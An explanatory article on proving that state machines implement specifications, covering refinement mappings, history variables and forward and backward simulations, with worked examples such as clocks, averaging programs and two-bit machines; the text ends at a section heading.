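# Forward and backward simulations, refinement mappings and prophecy variables

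## State machines and what it means for one to implement another

Forward simulations, backward simulations, refinement mappings and prophecy variables are tools of theoretical computer science for proving that a detailed system does only what a simpler description allows. The detailed system may be a circuit, a network protocol or a compiled program, and the simpler description may be only a few lines long. Both take the form of state machines. The proof relates the states of one machine to the states of the other and then checks single steps, instead of directly comparing every history the detailed system could produce.

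A *state machine* is a set of states, some of them initial, together with a relation that fixes which state may follow which. The set may be infinite, and the relation may leave a choice between several next states. A clock that displays only the hour makes a small example. Its state is the value of one variable, hr, and two formulas describe it completely:

- initial state: hr = 12
- step: hr′ = 1 if hr = 12, and hr′ = hr + 1 otherwise

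Here hr is the value before the step and hr′ is the value after it. A *run* of a machine is a sequence of states that begins with an initial state and continues by allowed steps. The only run of this clock is 12, 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. The example comes from Lamport and Merz's *Prophecy Made Simple* (2020). Leslie Lamport devised the temporal logic of actions, a language for writing state machines as formulas. He also developed much of the theory below.

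A list of which outputs go with which inputs is enough to specify a program that reads an input, computes and stops. It is not enough for a system that keeps running, so Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, specify the whole sequence of inputs and outputs.

### What an outside observer sees

Some of a machine's state is *visible* to an outside observer, and the rest is *internal*. Internal state is often there only to make the description easier to write. The natural way to specify a queue, for instance, is to keep a list of the elements waiting in it, although an outside observer sees only what goes in and what comes out. The *trace* of a run is the record of its visible parts.

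Lamport's *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (1996) illustrates the distinction with a story about a clock. A mathematician in hospital, who has lost his memory of everyday objects, is given a digital clock. His doctor fears that two displays might confuse him, so his friends put tape over the minutes. The clock has two variables, hr and min. Every step adds one to min, and when min goes from 59 back to 0, hr advances. With the tape on, hr is visible, min is internal, and the trace is a sequence of hours.

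A detailed machine, the *implementation*, *implements* a simpler one, the *specification*, when every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification. Jim Saxe, in a review printed with Abadi and Lamport's report, pictures a client who orders a box containing a certain circuit and receives an epoxy brick with the right wires sticking out and a different circuit inside. The client cannot detect the substitution without breaking the brick open, as long as everything that happens on the wires could also have happened with the circuit he ordered.

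Trace inclusion need not hold in both directions. Lamport's 1996 hour clock may start at any of the twelve hours, while the later clock by Lamport and Merz always starts at 12. The later clock implements the earlier one because its only trace is among the twelve that the earlier one allows. The earlier clock does not implement the later one, since it may start at 5. An implementation may therefore allow fewer traces than its specification, but it may not allow any that the specification rules out.

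### Steps that change nothing

By the formulas above, the taped clock does not implement the hour clock. The hour clock's rule makes hr change at every step, but the taped clock takes 59 steps between changes of the hour in which hr stays the same. In the story, the mathematician notices this when the tape comes off and his friends give him a new specification that includes minutes. He asks how removing the tape could have changed the behaviour of the hour display.

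Lamport argues that the first specification was wrong because it must also allow *stuttering steps*, which leave the machine's state unchanged. The specification with minutes must allow them too, since the next clock might display seconds. Two traces then count as the same if they differ only in how many times a state repeats before the next change, so the taped clock implements the hour clock.

Lamport's *Stuttering Steps* gives a physical reason for the rule. No global clock determines when all systems move, so a run is better thought of as the frames of a video, in which every state the system reaches appears on at least one frame. A faster camera puts the same state on more frames, and the result is still a valid video of the same system. If a specification forbade repeated frames, so that a clock's minute display had to change at every step, the universe could contain no clock that shows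 seconds. An ordinary formula such as x + y = 1 does not rule out the existence of another variable z.

Because the specification allows stuttering, a clock that stops at 7 and stutters forever satisfies it. Lamport excludes this by adding a condition, different in kind from the step rule, that the clock keeps advancing.

A *safety* property asserts that something bad never happens, and any run that violates it does so within finitely many steps. For example, the rule that the hour clock can change from 7 only to 8 is a safety property, because a jump from 7 to 9 violates it immediately, whatever the clock does later.

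A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the run could always continue in a way that satisfies it. For example, "the clock never stops permanently" is a liveness property, since a display stuck at 7 for a year could still move to 8.

Abadi and Lamport prove that the full runs of a state machine, including its internal parts, always form a safety property, so they add liveness as a further condition. Lamport and Merz separate safety from liveness because the two are proved differently, and they consider only safety.

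A machine is *deterministic* when its trace so far fixes its present state. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, give two conditions for this: the machine has exactly one initial state, and from any state a given finite sequence of visible actions can lead to at most one state. A deterministic machine can still make choices, as long as its trace shows which ones it made. For example, a machine that picks a number at random and displays it at once is deterministic. The taped clock makes no choices once it is running, but it is not deterministic, because an observer who sees 7 cannot tell 7:05 from 7:50. When the specification is deterministic, only one of its states is a candidate to match the implementation at any point in a trace.

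### Minus three and 1111100

Comparing traces assumes that the two machines have the same kind of visible state. Abadi and Lamport raise this point before they formally define a specification. Suppose the specification requires a register to start with the integer −3, and the implementation starts it with the bits 1111100. Whether the implementation is correct depends on how one reads the bits as an integer. In ones' complement, where flipping every bit of a number negates it, 1111100 is −3 and the implementation is correct. In two's complement, which most hardware uses today, the bits are −4, and as a plain binary number they are 124.

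Given an interpretation of the implementation's bits, one can translate the implementation into a machine whose visible states are those of the specification. Abadi and Lamport conclude that assuming one fixed set of visible states for all machines loses no generality. The rest of the theory builds on this assumption and takes the interpretation as given. A proof based on a wrong interpretation is still valid, and the method cannot detect the mistake.

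In Lamport's story, the first clock breaks, and its replacement changes the hour and minute displays one after the other. Between 7:59 and 8:00, it briefly shows either 7:00 or 8:59. If the displays are read literally, the new clock does not implement the old one, which never went from 7:59 to 7:00. But if the false 7:00 is read as 7:59 and the false 8:59 as 8:00, the times run in order again. The displays alone are not enough for this reading, because 7:00 is sometimes the true time. Lamport therefore gives the new clock an internal variable that is true exactly while the hour is changing. A translation that depends on this variable goes beyond Abadi and Lamport's, which works on visible states only.

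### From whole histories to single steps

A run of the implementation has the form (e₀, z₀), (e₁, z₁), (e₂, z₂), …, where each e is the visible part of a state and each z the internal part. To prove the implementation correct, we have to show that the trace e₀, e₁, e₂, … of every run belongs to the specification, which means finding internal states y₀, y₁, y₂, … such that (e₀, y₀), (e₁, y₁), (e₂, y₂), … is a run of the specification. This is difficult because there are usually infinitely many runs, each infinitely long, and because, as Abadi and Lamport point out, a single y may in general depend on the entire run of the implementation, including steps that have not happened yet.

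The proof is simpler if each y depends only on the e and z of the same moment. A function from implementation states to specification states then gives each y, and one need only check that the function sends initial states to initial states and allowed steps to allowed or stuttering steps. Such a function, with some conditions on it, is called a *refinement mapping*.

For the taped clock, the specification is Lamport's 1996 hour clock, which has no internal part, so the function maps each pair of hour and minute to the hour alone. Every starting time has an hour from 1 to 12, and the hour clock may start at any of these. A step with min below 59 leaves the hour unchanged, which is a stuttering step, and a step with min at 59 advances the hour by the hour clock's own rule. These cases cover every step, so the two clocks always agree, by induction. The proof checks only starting states and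 single steps, without mentioning infinite sequences.

A function from implementation states to specification states does not always exist, even when the implementation is correct. Because the two clocks have the same traces, the hour clock also implements the taped clock, but a proof in that direction must supply the minutes. The single step from 7 to 8 must match sixty steps of the taped clock, and no function of the displayed hour can produce them. Lamport adds stuttering steps to the hour clock so that it takes as many steps as the taped clock. Forward and backward simulations replace the function with a relation, in which one implementation state may correspond to several specification states. History and prophecy variables instead add information to the implementation's state.

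### Two styles, several names

The literature describes state machines in two styles. In Lamport's work, states are visible, and a trace is a sequence of states. In Lynch and Vaandrager's work, actions are visible. Each step has a label, one special label marks internal steps, and a trace is the sequence of the remaining labels. In this style, the hour clock might perform the action "strike" whenever the hour changes, while the taped clock would also take internal steps for the minutes. Internal actions serve the same purpose as stuttering in Lamport's style. Translations between the two styles exist, but Lynch and Vaandrager warn that results do not carry over automatically. For example, translating their version of history variables into Abadi and Lamport's setting gives a slightly different result from the original, because the two treat internal steps differently.

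The names vary more than the ideas do, and the variants in each row below are close relatives, not always exact synonyms.

| Name | Other names | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement mapping | refinement, abstraction function, abstraction mapping | a function from implementation states to specification states |
| Forward simulation | downward simulation, possibilities mapping | a relation that matches each step from its start onwards |
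| Backward simulation | upward simulation, prophecy mapping | a relation that matches each step from its end backwards |

Definitions can differ in the direction of the relation as well as its name. The downward simulations that Hoare, He and Sanders defined in 1987 go from the specification to the implementation. Lynch and Vaandrager show that, when there are no internal steps, the inverse of such a relation is a forward simulation.

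All of these go back to a problem that Robin Milner described in two handwritten memos at Swansea in 1970 and 1971, which are reproduced in decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025). He observed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for speed but still think in terms of the natural one. His example replaces every occurrence of a character in an array with another array, so that "foo" becomes "fbarbar". The program manipulates array positions, but its author thinks of strings. Milner wanted to make precise how the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written", and he combined the memos in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971). In a 2009 history of the subject, Davide Sangiorgi judges that Milner's most important contribution was perhaps the proof technique, which is to write down the pairs of related states and check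 each pair locally. Tony Hoare cited Milner's report in *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972), where an abstraction function links the two forms of the data, for example by mapping an array to the set it stores. *Data Refinement Refined* (1986), by He, Hoare and Sanders, returned to the problem, Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables in 1988, and Lynch and Vaandrager brought the competing definitions into one framework in 1995. By then forward simulations and history variables had long been used in practice, while backward simulations had been used much less.

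## Two programs that compute averages

Lamport and Merz explain refinement mappings with two machines that read integers one at a time and, after each one, output the average of all the integers so far. Machine A keeps only the count and the sum of its inputs, while machine B keeps the whole list. Given the inputs 3 and −2, both output 3 and then 1/2.

An observer sees two variables, in and out. The value of in is either an integer for which the machine has not yet produced an output or the non-numeric value rdy, which means the machine is ready for another input. The value of out is the latest average. Both machines start with in = rdy and out = 0, then alternate between input steps and output steps.

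The internal variables of A are num and sum, which both start at 0:

- input step: in = rdy, in′ is any integer, and out, num and sum stay the same
- output step: in ≠ rdy, in′ = rdy, num′ = num + 1, sum′ = sum + in, and out′ = sum′/num′

B has one internal variable, seq, which starts as the empty list ⟨⟩:

- input step: in = rdy, in′ is any integer, seq′ is seq with in′ added at the end, and out stays the same
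- output step: in ≠ rdy, in′ = rdy, out′ is the total of seq divided by its length, and seq stays the same

With the inputs 3 and −2, the two machines go through these states:

| | in | out | num (A) | sum (A) | seq (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | rdy | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⟨⟩ |
| input 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ |
| output | rdy | 3 | 1 | 3 | ⟨3⟩ |
| input −2 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ |
| output | rdy | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | ⟨3, −2⟩ |

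The visible columns are the same for both machines, but the internal ones change at different times. B adds −2 to its list as soon as the number arrives, while A adds it to the sum only when it produces the output.

### Four conditions on a mapping

Take B as the implementation and A as the specification. To prove that B implements A, we need a refinement mapping f from the states of B to those of A. Abadi and Lamport define such a mapping by four conditions:

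- **R1.** f keeps the visible part of every state.
- **R2.** f sends every initial state of the implementation to an initial state of the specification.
- **R3.** Whenever the implementation can step from s to t, either the specification can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) and f(t) are the same state.
- **R4.** f sends every run of the implementation to a run that satisfies the specification's liveness condition.

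R1 to R3 concern only single states and steps, but R4 concerns whole runs. Suppose A also had to answer every input eventually, but B did not. B could then accept the input 3 and stutter forever. R1 to R3 could still hold, because no step of that run is wrong, but R4 would fail. If B had the same requirement as A, R4 would hold, because the requirement concerns only the visible variable in, which f does not change.

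Abadi and Lamport point out that, in less convenient cases, one can still prove R4 from single steps by well-founded induction. For instance, one finds a quantity that cannot decrease for ever, such as the number of items left to process, and shows that it decreases until the required event happens. A and B as defined above have no liveness conditions, so R4 holds trivially for them.

If there is a refinement mapping f from the implementation to the specification, every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification. To prove this, take any trace of the implementation and a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … that produces it, and apply f to every state. By R2, f(s₀) is an initial state of the specification. By R3, each move from f(sᵢ) to f(sᵢ₊₁) is an allowed step or a stuttering step, so f(s₀), f(s₁), f(s₂), … is a run of the specification. By R4, this run satisfies the liveness condition.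 By R1, it has the same visible parts as the original run, so it produces the same trace.

### From the list to the count and the sum

R1 requires the function from B to A to leave in and out unchanged, so we only have to choose values for num and sum. The obvious choice, the length of seq and its total, fails on the first input. When 3 arrives, the length of B's list goes from 0 to 1, but A's input step leaves num at 0. A stuttering step cannot match B's step either, because in has changed.

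After an output step, the length and total of the list are the right values. While an input is pending, B has already added it to the list and A has not yet counted it, so we must leave it out:

- num = the length of seq if in = rdy, and otherwise the length of seq without its last element
- sum = the total of seq if in = rdy, and otherwise the total of seq without its last element

Lamport and Merz write the mapping in this form, as expressions to substitute for A's internal variables. Evaluating these expressions in each state of B gives the function f.

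R2 holds because the empty list has length 0 and total 0. For R3, there are two kinds of step to check.

An input step of B starts with in = rdy, so num is the length of seq. The step appends the new integer to seq and leaves in ≠ rdy, so num is now the length of the new list without its last element. That is the length of the old list, so num has not changed. By the same argument, sum has not changed either, so this is an input step of A.

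In an output step, the pending input i is the last element of seq. Before the step, num is one less than the length of seq, and sum is the total of seq minus i. The step sets in to rdy and leaves seq unchanged, so afterwards num is the length of seq and sum is its total. Thus num has increased by 1 and sum by i, as A's output step requires. B outputs the total of seq divided by its length, which is now sum divided by num. In the run above, the second output step changes num from 1 to 2 and sum from 3 to 1, and both machines output 1/2.

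### States that never occur

The check of the output step assumed that the pending input is the last element of the list. This is true in every state B can reach, but B's output rule doesn't require it. For example, when in = 5 and seq = ⟨3, 4⟩, the rule allows B to output 7/2. The mapping gives num = 1 and sum = 3 before the step, so A would have to add 5 to 3 and output 8/2. The outputs differ, so R3 fails.

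B can never get into this state, because the 5 would have gone onto the list when it arrived. A state is *reachable* if it occurs in some run, and the proof needs R3 only for steps between reachable states. It is usually hard to say exactly which states are reachable. Instead one looks for an *invariant*, a statement that is true in every reachable state and strong enough to make the check work. For B, the following is enough:

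> *seq* is a finite list of integers, *in* is an integer or *rdy*, and if *in* is not *rdy*, then *seq* is not empty and its last element equals *in*.

To prove that a statement is an invariant, it is again enough to show that it holds in every initial state and that every step preserves it. B starts with an empty list and in = rdy, so the statement holds there. An input step sets in to an integer and appends the same integer to seq. An output step leaves the list unchanged and sets in to rdy, so the last clause no longer requires anything. By induction, the statement holds in every reachable state, and the check of R3 may now assume it before and after every step. The state with in = 5 and seq = ⟨3, 4⟩ violates the invariant, so the check can ignore it.

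The invariant that Lamport and Merz print also requires out to be an integer. Their example run violates this requirement when the average reaches 1/2. The proof never uses the requirement, so one can delete it.

Abadi and Lamport state their four conditions without an invariant, assuming that the set of states already excludes those that violate the invariant the proof needs. This is equivalent to using an explicit invariant, because a machine that starts inside the invariant and cannot leave it has the same runs without the other states.

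### The other direction

A and B have the same traces, so A also implements B. This direction is more practical because B makes a clear specification, while A avoids storing every input. B keeps a list of all the inputs and outputs the list's total divided by its length, which is close to the ordinary definition of an average. *Hiding, Refinement, and Auxiliary Variables* (Lamport, 2019) uses a variant of the example in this direction, where the specification keeps the list and the implementation saves memory by keeping only the count and the sum.

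No refinement mapping from A to B exists. Suppose f were one. It must send A's initial state to B's initial state, in which the list is empty. Every step of A changes the visible variable in, so B must match each one with a real step. If A receives 3 and then −2, B's list must therefore be ⟨3, −2⟩, and if A receives 0 and then 1, it must be ⟨0, 1⟩. But after the second output, A is in the same state in both cases, with in = rdy, out = 1/2, num = 2 and sum = 1, so f would have to send one state to two different lists, which no function can do.

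In Lamport's 2019 variant, A updates the count and the sum as soon as an input arrives, so the mapping from the list to the two numbers needs no correction for a pending input. There is still no mapping back, because the two numbers do not determine the list.

Lamport points out that although the specification contains a list that no observer sees, an implementation need not store one, since only the traces have to match. He reports that in the early days of specifying concurrent systems, some researchers objected to such hidden state and wanted specifications to describe only the observable operations. He answers that this does not work in practice even for simple systems, and he invites the reader to describe a first-in-first-out queue in English without mentioning what is in the queue.

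### Adding the list to the proof

Since A lacks the information, we add it in a new internal variable h, which starts as the empty list. Every input step appends the new integer to h, every output step leaves h unchanged, and the rest of A stays the same. A variable like this, which records something about the past and doesn't influence the other variables, is called a *history variable*. The refinement mapping is then seq = h.

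The input step of the enlarged machine now matches B's input step. For the output step, A computes (sum + in)/(num + 1) and B computes the total of h divided by its length, so we need an invariant to show that these are equal. The formulas that defined the mapping in the first proof, which went in the other direction, now serve as that invariant. When in = rdy, num is the length of h and sum is its total. When an input is pending, that input is the last element of h, and num and sum are the length and total of the rest.

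The first half of the invariant is true in every reachable state, but proving it by induction also requires the second half. In a state with in = 5, num = 7, sum = 0 and h = ⟨⟩, the first half holds trivially because in is not rdy. An output step then leads to a state with in = rdy, num = 8 and h still empty, where the first half is false, so the induction fails. This often happens in such proofs, and the remedy is to strengthen the statement until each step preserves it.

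The list h exists only in the proof, and the running program still stores two numbers. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017), a guide for engineers who use Lamport's specification language, describes auxiliary variables as variables that do not alter the behaviour of the actual ones and need not be implemented.

### Why the traces stay the same

The enlarged machine implements B, but we wanted to know about A itself. The argument is complete only if adding h has neither created nor removed any traces. Abadi and Lamport give five conditions that guarantee this:

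- **H1.** Each state of the new machine consists of a state of the old machine and a value of h.
- **H2.** Removing h from the new machine's initial states gives exactly the old machine's initial states.
- **H3.** Removing h from any step of the new machine gives a step of the old machine or a stuttering step.
- **H4.** If the old machine can step from s to s′, then from s with any value of h that the new machine allows there, the new machine can step to s′ with some value of h.
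- **H5.** A run of the new machine satisfies the liveness condition exactly when the same run without h satisfies the old one.

H3 ensures that the new machine does nothing the old machine could not do. It would fail if, for example, an output step copied the first element of h into out. H4 ensures that h never blocks a step the old machine could take. It would fail if the new machine accepted an input only while h had fewer than a hundred elements, because the 101st input would then be impossible.

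To prove that the traces are the same, we turn each run of either machine into a run of the other with the same visible parts. Removing h from every state of a run of the new machine gives a run of the old machine, by H2, H3 and H5. In the other direction, let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be a run of the old machine. By H2, there is a value h₀ to go with s₀, and by H4, there is then an h₁ to go with s₁, an h₂ to go with s₂, and so on. The resulting run satisfies the liveness condition by H5.

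The second half works because one can choose the values of h in order from the start of the run. Each choice depends only on what has already happened, so it never has to be revised. A prophecy variable has to satisfy an extra condition because its values must fit what happens later.

In practice, people rarely check H1 to H5 separately. Lamport and Merz give a recipe that always works. The initial condition gets an equation that sets the first value of h, and each kind of step gets an equation h′ = F, where F may mention the old value of h and both the old and new values of the machine's variables. For the averages, F is "h with in′ added at the end" on an input step and "h" on an output step. An equation of this form always gives h′ a value and restricts nothing else, so it cannot block a step. If a step counts as two kinds at once, either equation can be used.

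### A clock that shows one bit

Abadi and Lamport's own example of missing history is a three-bit clock that counts from 000 to 111 and starts again. The specification requires a system to display up to three of the clock's lowest bits, so it may display only the last one. The implementation has no internal state and alternates between 0 and 1. An observer who sees one bit cannot tell the implementation from the clock, so the implementation is correct.

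Yet there is no refinement mapping. The implementation has only two states, so a mapping would have to assign one clock reading to 0 and one to 1. Suppose it assigned 000 to 0 and 001 to 1. The step from 0 to 1 is then right, but the step back from 1 to 0 would take the clock from 001 to 000, when its next reading should be 010. Any other choice fails in the same way, because the display repeats every two steps and the clock only every eight.

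In Lamport's story, the minutes of the taped clock could not be derived from the hour clock because the hour clock took too few steps. Here both machines change the visible bit at every step, and only the memory is missing. A history variable h that ranges from 0 to 3 can provide the two hidden bits. It starts at 0, stays the same when the display goes from 0 to 1, and increases by 1 modulo 4 when the display goes from 1 to 0. Writing h in binary and appending the displayed bit gives the clock readings 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 and so on. Every combination of h and the displayed bit is a valid clock reading, so this proof needs no invariant.

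How much a history variable has to record thus depends on the specification. It is two bits for the clock, a list that grows without limit for the averages, and a set in an example from the 2017 guide by Lamport and Merz. In that example, a server receives integers and answers Hi if the latest is the largest so far, Lo if it is the smallest, Both if it is both, and None if it is neither. One machine keeps the set of all inputs, and another keeps only the smallest and the largest. A simple mapping takes the set to its smallest and largest elements, or to ∞ and −∞ while the set is empty. The opposite direction needs a history variable, because the second machine is in the same state after the inputs 1, 5, 3 as after 1, 5, 4.

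### Where history variables came from

History variables are older than refinement mappings in their present form. They come from proofs about *concurrent* programs, in which several processes run at the same time and their steps can interleave in many orders. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) recalls that he started writing such programs around 1973 and soon found them hard to get right. Around 1975, he and a few other computer scientists began to extend the standard methods for proving ordinary programs correct so that they also worked for concurrent ones.

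Abadi and Lamport cite Susan Owicki's 1975 doctoral thesis at Cornell for the history variable. The method she developed with David Gries attaches an assertion to each point in a program, and one process's assertions may need to reflect how far another process has got. According to *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, a paper from the 1990s, Owicki and Gries avoided mentioning these positions explicitly only by adding auxiliary variables that recorded them.

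A small example shows why such a variable is needed. Suppose that two processes each add 1, in a single step, to a shared variable x that starts at 0. To prove that x ends at 2, we need to know which process has already made its addition when x is 1, and we cannot tell this from the value of x. We therefore give each process an auxiliary variable that starts at 0 and becomes 1 in the same step as its addition. The sum of the two auxiliary variables always equals x, and this invariant implies that x is 2 when both processes have finished. Like h in the averages example, each auxiliary variable records something about the past and does not affect the program's behavior.

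The 2017 guide notes that people sometimes called these variables "ghost" variables. Lamport recalls in a note on Abadi and Lamport's paper that by the mid-1980s it was common knowledge that a refinement mapping might need history variables, and that Simon Lam and Udaya Shankar used them to build essentially all of their mappings. Then Jim Saxe found a simple example in which history variables were not enough.

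## Two bits chosen early or late

Recording the past does not help when the specification makes a choice earlier than it has to. Abadi and Lamport describe a system that displays ten values one after another. The specification picks all ten before displaying any, while the implementation picks each value as it displays it. An observer sees ten arbitrary values either way, so each machine implements the other. But there is no refinement mapping from the implementation to the specification, because the specification's internal state has to contain values that the implementation has not picked yet.

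An example with two bits is enough to show the problem. The specification, Early, picks both bits in one internal step, then displays them in order, one at a time. The implementation, Late, displays one bit, either 0 or 1, and then displays another. We describe both in the style of Lynch and Vaandrager, where actions are visible. Displaying a 0 is one action, displaying a 1 is another, and a trace is the sequence of bits displayed.

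Late's state is the string of bits displayed so far, so Late has seven states: start, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Early's state also contains the bits that it has picked but not yet displayed, which we write in brackets. When 0 and then 1 appear on the display, the machines go through these states:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| at the beginning | start | start |
| after the secret pick | (01) | start |
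| after the first display | 0(1) | 0 |
| after the second display | 01 | 01 |

Neither machine has a liveness condition, so a run may stop at any point. Both machines therefore have the same seven traces: the empty one, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11.

MIT's *Generalizing Abstraction Functions* (2006), a handout for a course on computer systems, uses a similar pair. One machine picks 2 or 3, outputs 1, and then outputs the number it picked. The other outputs 1 before it picks.

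### One direction is easy

To prove that Early implements Late, we can use a refinement mapping that erases the brackets and their contents. It sends both start and (01) to start, 0(1) to 0, and 01 to 01. Early's secret pick becomes a stuttering step, and each display step in Early becomes the same display step in Late.

In the other direction, a mapping must send Late's start to Early's start, since Early has no other initial state. When Late displays 0, it moves to state 0, which the mapping must send to 0(0) or 0(1), the two states Early can reach from start by displaying 0. If the mapping sends it to 0(0), it fails when Late displays 1 next, because Early can then only display 0. If the mapping sends it to 0(1), it fails when Late displays another 0. So there is no refinement mapping from Late to Early. Adding a history variable would not change this, because Late's state already records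 everything that has happened.

Early takes two steps, a pick and a display, where Late takes one, and Lynch and Vaandrager's definitions allow this. The specification *matches* a step of the implementation if it can go from one state to another in finitely many steps whose only visible action is the one the implementation performed. If the implementation's step is internal, the specification must perform no visible action and may stay where it is.

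### Forward simulations

A function has to choose between 0(0) and 0(1), so we might try a relation that links state 0 to both. Lynch and Vaandrager call a relation between the states of the implementation and those of the specification a *forward simulation* if it satisfies two conditions:

- **F1.** The relation links every initial state of the implementation to at least one initial state of the specification.
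- **F2.** If the implementation can step from s to t, and the relation links s to u, then the specification can match the step by going from u to some state v that the relation links to t.

In the averages example, no function maps the count and sum to the list, but a relation can link each count and sum to every list that has them. If an input is pending, it must be the last element of the list, and we leave it out of the count and sum. With no input pending, a count of 2 and a sum of 1 go with ⟨3, −2⟩, ⟨0, 1⟩, ⟨−5, 6⟩ and infinitely many other lists. If the next input is 4, we can append it to any of these lists, and the next average is 5/3 for all of them. F2 therefore holds whichever list we start from, and the proof needs no history variable. The MIT handout does the same for a small statistics module that stores only the count, the sum and the sum of the squares, while the specification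 keeps all the values.

The same idea fails for Late and Early. By F1, the relation links Late's start to Early's start. By F2, it must then link state 0 to 0(0), to 0(1), or to both. F2 applies to each linked state separately, so even if the relation links state 0 to both, each of them must be able to match both of Late's next steps. But Early cannot display 1 from 0(0), and it cannot display 0 from 0(1). The relation therefore cannot link state 0 to either of them, and no forward simulation exists.

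For Late, this follows from the lack of a refinement mapping. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if exactly one run leads to each state of the implementation, then any forward simulation contains a refinement mapping. To construct the mapping, we choose a related initial state of the specification for each initial state of the implementation, then continue step by step. Each later state has only one predecessor, so its image has to fit only one earlier choice. They suggest that in such cases one might look for the mapping directly, because mappings are usually easier to check.

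### Backward simulations

What we need is a relation in which 0(0) accounts for the runs that continue with 0 and 0(1) accounts for those that continue with 1. Lynch and Vaandrager get this by turning the step condition around. A relation is a *backward simulation* if it satisfies three conditions:

- **B1.** The relation links every state of the implementation to at least one state of the specification.
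- **B2.** Every state of the specification that the relation links to an initial state of the implementation is itself initial.
- **B3.** If the implementation can step from s to t, and the relation links t to v, then the specification can match the step by going to v from some state u that the relation links to s.

In F2 we know where the specification is before the step and have to find a state for it afterwards. In B3 we know where it is after the step and have to find a state it could have come from. (The verified compiler CompCert uses the names "forward" and "backward" for a different distinction.)

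The following relation is a backward simulation from Late to Early:

| State of Late | Linked states of Early |
|---|---|
| start | start |
| 0 | 0(0), 0(1) |
| 1 | 1(0), 1(1) |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | the state with the same two bits |

B1 holds because every state of Late appears in the table. B2 holds because the relation links Late's only initial state to Early's only initial state. For B3, we take each step of Late and each state that the relation links to its end. If the first bit is 0, there are four cases:

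| Step of Late | Early must end in | Early can start from | Early's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| start to 0 | 0(0) | start | pick 00, display 0 |
| start to 0 | 0(1) | start | pick 01, display 0 |
| 0 to 00 | 00 | 0(0) | display 0 |
| 0 to 01 | 01 | 0(1) | display 1 |

The four cases that begin with 1 are the same except for the first bit. In the last two rows, each link from state 0 has to account for only one continuation, whereas in the forward direction each had to account for both.

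The relation leaves out Early's states (00), (01), (10) and (11), because B1 requires links only for the implementation's states. Linking Late's start to any of them would violate B2.

Without B1 the definition would be useless, since a relation with no links satisfies B2 and B3. F1 prevents this in a forward simulation by requiring a link at the start of every run, and F2 then ensures a link after each step.

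With ten bits instead of two, the relation would link Late's state after the first display to 2⁹ = 512 states of Early, one for each possible value of the remaining nine bits. After nine displays, it would link Late's state to only two states of Early.

### Why one bit is not enough

Suppose Early picks a single bit in secret and then displays it, while Late picks its bit as it displays it. Then there is a refinement mapping from Late to Early, which sends start to start, 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. When Late displays 0, Early matches this by picking 0 and displaying it. Nothing visible happens between Early's pick and its display, so we can delay the pick until Late has chosen. With two bits, Early has to pick the second before it displays the first, but Late picks its second bit only after displaying the first.

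This depends on allowing several steps to match one. Griffioen and Vaandrager, in *A Theory of Normed Simulations*, also study *step refinements*, in which at most one step of the specification matches each step of the implementation. There is no step refinement from the one-bit Late to the one-bit Early, because Early cannot display anything in its first step. Griffioen and Vaandrager are interested in such restrictions because proof software handles single steps much more easily than sequences of unknown length. Whether a relation satisfies a condition like F2 is undecidable in general, even when the underlying logic is decidable. Their *normed* simulations let the specification take its internal steps one at a time, as long as a quantity called the norm decreases with each.

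A single choice is also enough to rule out a forward simulation if the specification's initial state already fixes it. In an example from Lynch and Vaandrager, the specification has two initial states, one that allows only the action a and one that allows only a′. The implementation has one initial state, which allows both actions. F1 requires a forward simulation to link this state to at least one of the specification's initial states, which allows only one of the actions and so cannot match the other. A backward simulation links the implementation's state to both, which B2 permits because both are initial.

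### A message lost in a crash

Choosing too early does not necessarily make Early a badly written specification. The MIT handout argues that a specification should be as clear as possible to its users, even if this makes the proof harder, because more people will use it than implement it. It gives several examples in which the clearest specification makes its choice too early.

A channel that delivers messages in order may lose some of them in a crash. In the simplest specification, the crash itself deletes some of the waiting messages. Most practical systems, including TCP, number their messages and discard any that arrive after one with a higher number. If two messages are still in transit after a crash, the earlier one is lost if and only if the later one overtakes it. That may happen long after the crash, when the system is running normally again.

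The handout therefore gives a second specification, in which a crash only marks the waiting messages. When the receiver asks for a message, the channel may skip marked messages or deliver them. The two specifications have the same traces, but there is no forward simulation from the second to the first.

A backward simulation works here by linking each queue with marks to every queue that results from deleting any subset of the marked messages. For instance, if A and B are waiting and both are marked, it links their queue to four queues: A and B, only A, only B, and the empty queue. To check the crash step, suppose the simpler specification has to end up with only B. Before the crash it could have held both messages, and the crash could have deleted A.

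The handout advises using this kind of reasoning only in a proof between two short specifications. A proof of the real program then starts from the specification that chooses late and should not need any backward reasoning.

### Why a simulation proves trace inclusion

Given a forward simulation, we can build a run of the specification with the same trace as any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the implementation. F1 gives us an initial state u₀ of the specification linked to s₀. By F2, the specification can match the step from s₀ to s₁ by going from u₀ to some u₁ linked to s₁, and it can match each later step in the same way. We never have to revise a choice, so this also works for infinite runs. It doesn't matter how many states the relation links to each sᵢ, and in the averages example there were infinitely many.

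For a backward simulation, we start from the last state sₙ of a finite run. By B1, the relation links sₙ to some state uₙ of the specification. By B3, the specification can match the last step by moving to uₙ from some state uₙ₋₁ linked to sₙ₋₁. We continue backwards until we reach a state u₀ linked to s₀. By B2, u₀ is initial, so u₀, u₁, …, uₙ is a run of the specification with the same trace. For instance, when Late displays 0 and then 1, it ends in 01, which the relation links to Early's 01. Early must have reached 01 from 0(1), and 0(1) from start.

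An infinite run has no last state to start the argument from. We can still apply the argument to its first step, its first two steps, and so on, which gives a matching run for each. But these matching runs may begin in different states and have nothing in common, so they need not combine into one infinite run.

### An endless string of a's

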